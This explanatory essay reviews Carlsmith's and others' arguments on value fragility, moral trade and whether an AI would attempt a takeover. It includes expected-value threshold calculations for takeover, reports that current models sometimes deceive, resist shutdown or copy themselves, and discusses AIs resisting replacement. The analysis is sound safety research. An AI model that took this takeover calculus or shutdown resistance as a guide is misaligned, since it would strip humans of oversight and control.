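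Carlsmith argues that when a single mind acts on slightly wrong values, nothing outside it can correct the error. Many agents can correct one another, but each pushes toward its own values rather than those of an outsider whose values none of them fully share. The outsider benefits if the agents' errors point in different directions and cancel out. If the agents are AIs with similar errors from similar training, they may all agree on the same mistake.

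Cotton-Barratt also argues that many human values are broadly prosocial. Everyone wants others to behave prosocially, so in a world of many agents everyone has a reason to reward those who do and punish those who don't. This can meet Carlsmith's condition, because these incentives produce honesty and cooperation even if nobody values either for its own sake. But they mainly protect those who can reward or punish others, which outsiders can't do. Competition may also favor ruthlessness in some circumstances.

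His remaining point, that diverse viewpoints can stop a single mind from overlooking something important, meets the condition most clearly. For example, the happiness and beauty agents each supply what the other omits. How much this helps depends on whether A's values can be satisfied in separate pieces. Yudkowsky imagined one future with real discoveries that nobody enjoys, and another in which people enjoy discoveries they haven't made. A universe split evenly between the two would still have nobody who enjoys a real discovery.

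### When trade helps an outsider

If the agents trade, they can do better than if each used its half separately. Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* defines moral trade as an exchange after which both parties think that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, applies this idea to the far future as part of the *Better Futures* series from the research organization Forethought. It assumes that only a narrow range of futures captures most of the achievable value, and examines whether people might still reach one by bargaining.

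Groups with different values could sometimes easily all get most of what they want. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly the best future they could imagine. MacAskill previously put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these and other arguments, he now puts it at 5–10%.

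However, this hope mostly relies on a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, who have the correct values and can bargain for them. It therefore has the same limitation as Barnett's reply. The essay separately concludes that if nobody aims at the good, which is closer to the outsider's situation, reaching a mostly great future would take an extraordinary coincidence. People may produce knowledge because it's useful, for example, but they would produce far less than if they wanted as much of it as possible, just as somebody who wants books only to be well-read will own far fewer than somebody who wants as many as possible. This doesn't show that the outsider gets almost nothing, since a future can fall well short of mostly great and still contain a lot of value.

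Trade can help an outsider even when nobody represents them. Suppose two agents own a galaxy each. One wants bliss and the other wants wisdom, while the outsider, A, values only lives that contain both. Without trade, one galaxy has bliss without wisdom and the other has wisdom without bliss, so A gets nothing. But suppose a life with both qualities gives each agent 90% as much value, per unit of resources, as the life it would have chosen alone. If the agents fill both galaxies with such lives, each gets 1.8 galaxies' worth of value instead of 1, and A gets two galaxies of what A wants.

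Forethought calls such a compromise a hybrid good. In this example, the agents gain only if the hybrid gives each of them more than 50%. Paperclips and staples offer no such gain if no object counts as both. An outsider who values freedom also gains nothing from lives that are blissful and wise but not free.

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that good hybrids will exist if both value systems are linear in resources and very specific about what is best. They also describe a "narcissism of small differences," in which values that look only slightly different can be the hardest to reconcile. For example, two people who care about worship but believe in different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, because no act of worship serves both gods.

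Another kind of trade depends on values the agents share. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers people who each care most about something that nobody else values, such as simulated copies of themselves, but also care a little about something they all value. Suppose three agents own a galaxy each. Each gets a value of 1 from a galaxy full of copies of itself, and 0.4 from a galaxy full of happy civilizations, whoever owns it. Acting alone, each chooses copies. If all three switch to happy civilizations, each gets 1.2 instead of 1. With only two agents, each would get 0.8 from switching, so they wouldn't switch.

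A third agent thus changes the outcome for the whole universe, and an outsider who values happy civilizations gets everything instead of nothing. In the essay's larger example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion, and each values the common good only one five-billionth as much as copies of themselves. They spend nothing on the common good without coordination and $99 trillion with it. A dictator with the same preferences and all the money would also spend nothing on it.

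The outsider's gain depends on what the others agree on. If they all want to leave large parts of space as nature reserves, an outsider who sees no value in reserves and a little value in the copies would prefer that they not cooperate. They might also agree on something A considers bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively.

The agents may fail to cooperate. In the three-agent example, if the other two have already switched, the third gets 1.8 by keeping its own galaxy for copies and only 1.2 by joining them. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs removes this incentive to hold out, but it fails if anyone refuses. If the contract needs only 90% of people, each has a reason to let the others contribute instead. An agent might even change its own values so that it no longer wants the common good, and nobody would bother to ask it to contribute. Forethought finds these problems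 surprisingly hard to solve even with superintelligent help, and currently prefers governments that can tax people. These problems are also a reason to doubt that many agents would merge as readily as the equivalence argument assumes.

Agents may also overcome free-riding without a contract. An agent may fund the common good because it treats its own choice as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere in the universe will choose. But a dictator could have the same reason to fund it, in which case the number of powerful agents on Earth would matter less.

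Bargaining also creates a danger that a sole ruler doesn't face. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her resources. Alice has no reason to threaten an outsider who cares about animals but has nothing she wants. But if Bob refuses and she carries out her threat, the outcome is as bad by the outsider's values as by Bob's. On views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones, carrying out such threats could destroy most of the future's value even if it used only a small fraction of all resources.

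## What value fragility implies for AI takeover

Carlsmith asks three questions about fragility and takeover: how good the future would be if a superintelligence took over, whether it would try to take over if that were very easy, and whether it would still try if that were hard.

Value fragility bears most directly on how good the future would be, and Carlsmith thinks strong concern is reasonable if we assume a takeover has happened. But whether we should expect an AI to attempt a takeover, especially a violent or illegal one, depends on how it rates its options.

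### What an AI would weigh

To compare those options, Carlsmith uses a framework from his earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024). The framework starts with some preconditions. The AI has to choose its actions by planning, and it has to care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to be useful. An AI that must fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes months.

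If an AI meets these conditions, whether it tries to take over depends on five factors. Non-takeover satisfaction is how much it values its best benign option, meaning the best one that doesn't involve trying to take over. Ambition is how much it values the situation it would be in after a successful takeover. Inhibition is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to take over, such as lying or killing. The fourth factor is its estimated chance of success, and the fifth is its aversion to failure, or how bad it would consider a failed attempt.

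In a 2025 revision of the framework, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could try to hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. Whether she does depends on more than how useful the money would be to her. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants the money, given that she would have to spend it abroad under a false identity. She may have inhibitions about lying and stealing. She puts her chance of success at about 50%, and failure could mean anything from not getting into the system to going to prison.

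### When takeover is easy

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI takeover, found in Yudkowsky's writing and in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, relies heavily on the assumption that the AI is so capable that it could take over very easily, by many different methods. Such an AI would be almost sure to succeed, so it could ignore how bad failure would be. With so many methods to choose from, it could probably also find one that its inhibitions allow. Even a slight reason to prefer being in charge would then be enough to motivate a takeover.

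Bostrom imagines an AI that is tasked with making at least one paperclip and takes over the world to check and recheck that it has succeeded. Carlsmith finds the example silly but instructive, because it shows that Bostrom assumes a takeover would involve almost no effort or risk for the AI.

This argument doesn't depend on value fragility. Even if a human-run future gave the AI 99% of the value it could possibly get, the AI would still have reason to take over for the last 1% if it lost nothing by doing so.

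The argument seems to apply even to a very virtuous superintelligence whose ideal universe humans would love. It could do more good with more power, and with so many methods to choose from, it could find a way to gain power that broke no moral or legal rule. Carlsmith allows that its inhibitions might still rule out every available path, or that it might object to ruling the world because doing so would conflict with its commitment to fairness, legitimacy or pluralism. He calls values of the second kind "intrinsically unambitious." He suspects that people who doubt a virtuous AI would seize power expect it to have an aversion of this kind.

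Carlsmith counts even rule by Yudkowsky's sovereign AI as a takeover, although the dictator would be benevolent. (He believes Yudkowsky advises against trying to build such an AI, mainly because it would be too difficult.) So getting the AI's values exactly right would change what happens after the takeover but wouldn't prevent it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith says that even this AI would have gone rogue, and that he wants to avoid that outcome too.

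### Whether most goals favor power

The easy-takeover argument needs the premise that most AIs with long-term goals would gain at least something from taking over. Carlsmith raises several doubts about this. The available kind of takeover may be unattractive. You might like to be given a flourishing kingdom, but not if you had to destroy it with nuclear weapons to get it. The AI may also care about other things that taking over would interfere with. Someone who wants to spend the week with their family and make one paperclip has little reason to leave on a month-long campaign of conquest to be surer of making the paperclip. You can reply that a powerful enough AI could take the kingdom intact, or conquer the world without leaving home, but each reply assumes that the AI is even more powerful.

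Carlsmith also questions whether a claim about most possible motives supports a conclusion about a particular AI's motives. He credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with a comparison to cars. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to expect a particular car to fail. It is an open empirical question whether developers can select motives as well as carmakers can arrange parts.

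David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) develops the criticism further. Bostrom had argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power because it would help them achieve a wide range of goals. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The case for catastrophe requires a stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad calls this claim "catastrophic goal pursuit" and argues that the leading arguments don't establish it.

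Some of those arguments start from training failures. For example, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but thinks they are far too mild to support the conclusion. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that alone gives no reason to expect it to overthrow humanity.

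Carlsmith's framework helps show where the disagreement lies. If a takeover had no downside by the green-tea AI's own standards, the AI would take over for the sake of the tea. But if the rest of its values are nearly right, it may consider disempowering humanity terrible in itself, and then every takeover would have a downside. The AI would then be one of Carlsmith's exceptions, which Thorstad in effect expects to be common.

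Carlsmith's evidence for this is thin. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can identify what people consider wrong, but not that it would act accordingly when the stakes were real. He notes that current models sometimes deceive people, resist shutdown or try to copy themselves elsewhere, though mostly to pursue goals humans can recognize, such as being helpful or finishing a task.

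Other arguments use theorems. In 2021, Alex Turner and colleagues modeled an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. They proved that if one choice keeps more options open than another, it is optimal under at least as many ways of assigning the rewards to the states. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle in any of three other states. Shutting down is best in only a quarter of the ways to assign four different rewards to these four states.

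Thorstad objects that we can learn little about what a trained agent will want by shuffling rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped is possible, but Thorstad could not easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more shuffles that favor crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

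Carlsmith also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland," a vast network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same theorem, most shuffles would then favor going to Dreamland. So either this is a remarkably easy way to make AIs safe, or the number of available states poorly predicts what a sophisticated agent will do.

These objections leave the premise unproved but don't show that it is false. They also concern a claim about a wide range of agents, but if takeover were as easy as the classic argument assumes, a single AI with sufficiently bad goals could be enough to cause one.

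### When takeover is hard

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence could take over easily if AI capabilities rise very fast. But he thinks people may be able to prevent this, because many slightly weaker AIs would already exist and some could help guard the new one. He is less confident about preventing several AIs from taking over together. He also cares about how the weaker AIs behave, since their work could help make later ones safe.

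An AI that might fail to take over has to consider how much it would gain by succeeding. Suppose its best benign option is to help humans, who then use that help to optimize the universe for their own values. If value fragility holds in both directions, the AI will consider this future nearly worthless, just as humans would see little value in a universe optimized for the AI's values. It then has far more to gain from taking over, and may try even if it will probably fail.

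Carlsmith thinks something like this lies behind the common feeling that humans and AIs are in a "battle for the future." If each side considers the other's ideal future worthless, both have almost everything at stake, even while the AIs are too weak to dominate.

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not Carlsmith's own, shows how much fragility could matter. Let S be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, B the value of its best benign option, and p its chance of success. An attempt is worth more than the benign option if pS + (1 − p)F is greater than B, which means that

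p > (B − F)/(S − F).

Let S = 100 and F = 0. If the human-run future gives the AI nearly everything it wants, so that B = 99, a successful takeover gains it only the last 1% of value, and the attempt is worth the risk only if the chance of success exceeds 99%. If the AI finds that future nearly worthless, so that B = 1, any chance above 1% is enough.

Inhibition raises the threshold. Suppose B = 1 and the AI dislikes the lies it would have to tell. If the lies subtract 50 from the value of success alone, the threshold rises from 1% to 2%. If they also subtract 50 from the value of failure, it rises to 51%. The second case is more common, because an AI usually has to lie before it knows whether its plan will work.

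The threshold also rises if the AI needs allies. Suppose ten AIs with different values have to cooperate and then divide everything equally. If their values are linear in resources, success is worth only 10 to each, and the threshold at B = 1 is 10%. If B is above 10, no chance of success is high enough. Needing allies raises the threshold less if the AIs are copies of one model with the same goals, because they don't need to divide anything.

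The value the AI places on a failed takeover matters as much as the other values, and setting it at 0 was a strong assumption. Suppose the AI values the human-run future at 99, and humans would go on to build almost the same future after defeating it, so that F = 98. The threshold for attempting takeover then falls from 99% to 50%. An AI that likes what humans would do can therefore still try to take over if failing would leave it only slightly worse off.

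### What fragility's effect on the AI depends on

Carlsmith gives several reasons why an AI might not see a human-run future as nearly worthless, even if value is fragile. For example, humans might not optimize the future to extremes. This would make the future more valuable to an AI whose values are close to ours, but probably not to a paperclip maximizer. The human-run future might also be multipolar, in which case the AI would find it nearly worthless only if multipolar value fragility is also true.

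The AI also has to care about the distant future. If it cares only about the next few years, it has no reason to mind what humans later do with the galaxies. It may do best by its own standards by following instructions and completing its current task. Even an AI with some long-term goals may have enough other motives to be reasonably satisfied with human control, or to reject the steps a takeover would require.

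Finally, the AI has to recognize that its values are fragile in this way. Carlsmith finds it somewhat strange to imagine AIs reasoning in such philosophical terms, but he expects a smart enough agent to recognize fragility if it is real. The AI's decision depends on its own estimate of B, so an AI that wrongly believed a human-run future would be worthless would have the same reason to attempt a takeover as one that was right.

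### Making the benign option better

Humans can also raise B, for example through niceness. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that some human value systems already include niceness, at least toward certain kinds of beings that matter morally. But it has to be strong enough to compete with people's other priorities, and people also have to know what would be good for the AI without mixing in their own preferences about what it should want.

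Carlsmith puts more weight on institutions and commitments, which could guarantee AIs an acceptable future even if people don't care about the AIs' values for their own sake. This takes few resources if the AI's values are resource-satiable. A promise of 1% of all resources might give such an AI 99% of the value it could possibly get, making B 99, whereas the same promise makes B only 1 for an AI whose values are linear in resources. If a takeover is practically certain to succeed, even the easily satisfied AI may want the remaining 1% of value.

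A promised share also gives the AI something to lose. If B rises from 1 to 50 and the AI would forfeit the gain by attempting a takeover, F stays at 0 and the threshold rises to 50%. But if humans make the whole future more to the AI's liking, and would do so even after a failed attempt, F might rise to 49, which would put the threshold at only about 2%. Developers could instead make failure worse for the AI, but Carlsmith urges great caution about this for both ethical and practical reasons.

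He doesn't work out how to make such promises credible, but links to a recent paper as an example. The paper is probably *AI Rights for Human Safety* by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, which Barnett recommended in a forum post of the same name two days before Carlsmith's essay appeared.

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in the *Virginia Law Review* version of *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law is likely to put humans and advanced AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by trying to disempower the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither tried. The law treats AIs as company property. If an AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the AI has a reason to resist. Threatening to punish the AI does little to deter it, because it already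 expects humans to shut it down. In the calculation above, B is no higher than F, so any chance of success is worth taking.

Salib and Goldstein think that an obvious remedy, giving AIs a right not to be shut down arbitrarily, would probably fail because humans can't credibly promise to respect the right as AIs become more capable. The right would also benefit AIs only by making humans worse off, and whether it would produce peace depends heavily on uncertain assumptions about what each side stands to gain.

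Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue. But courts could enforce ordinary deals, in which humans might trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each deal leaves both sides better off, and Salib and Goldstein argue that the prospect of many future deals would be worth far more than victory.

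In a comment on the framework, Barnett makes a related case for peace, arguing that an AI could sell its services and lawfully buy an enormous number of paperclips, without the losses and dangers of a war in which other AIs might fight against it. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replies that violence also brought losses and risks for early humans, who often fought one another, yet they were largely responsible for the Neanderthals' extinction. Barnett accepts that a more intelligent population sometimes displaces a less intelligent one, but denies that this happens by default.

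Cotton-Barratt worries instead that once AIs had lawfully acquired most of the world's power, they might decide that humans use too many resources. They could then legally reduce human rights and numbers until only a small population remained in something like a nature reserve. Raising B in this way could prevent a violent takeover but still leave humans with little control.

Trade also requires humans to have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could remain valuable even if AIs were better at every task, because an AI's time might be worth more elsewhere. Trade would then benefit both sides, but an AI might still gain more by seizing humans' land, energy and computers. For example, if trade is worth 60 to the AI, a successful takeover 100 and a failed one 0, attacking has the higher expected value once its chance of success passes 60%. Trade might help the AI reach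 that threshold sooner by making it richer. Salib and Goldstein say that the rights they propose for AIs are no panacea, and they consider adding legal duties.

It is harder for humans to make credible promises to an AI whose values take a lot of resources to satisfy. Suppose a broken promise is worth nothing to the AI. A promise worth 90 if kept then has an expected value of 18 if the AI thinks humans have a 20% chance of keeping it, while a promise worth 30 with a 90% chance has an expected value of 27. An AI that wants computing time can test human reliability through many small deals, but one that wants a large share of the galaxies has to trust people to hand it over long after they have stopped needing the AI's help.
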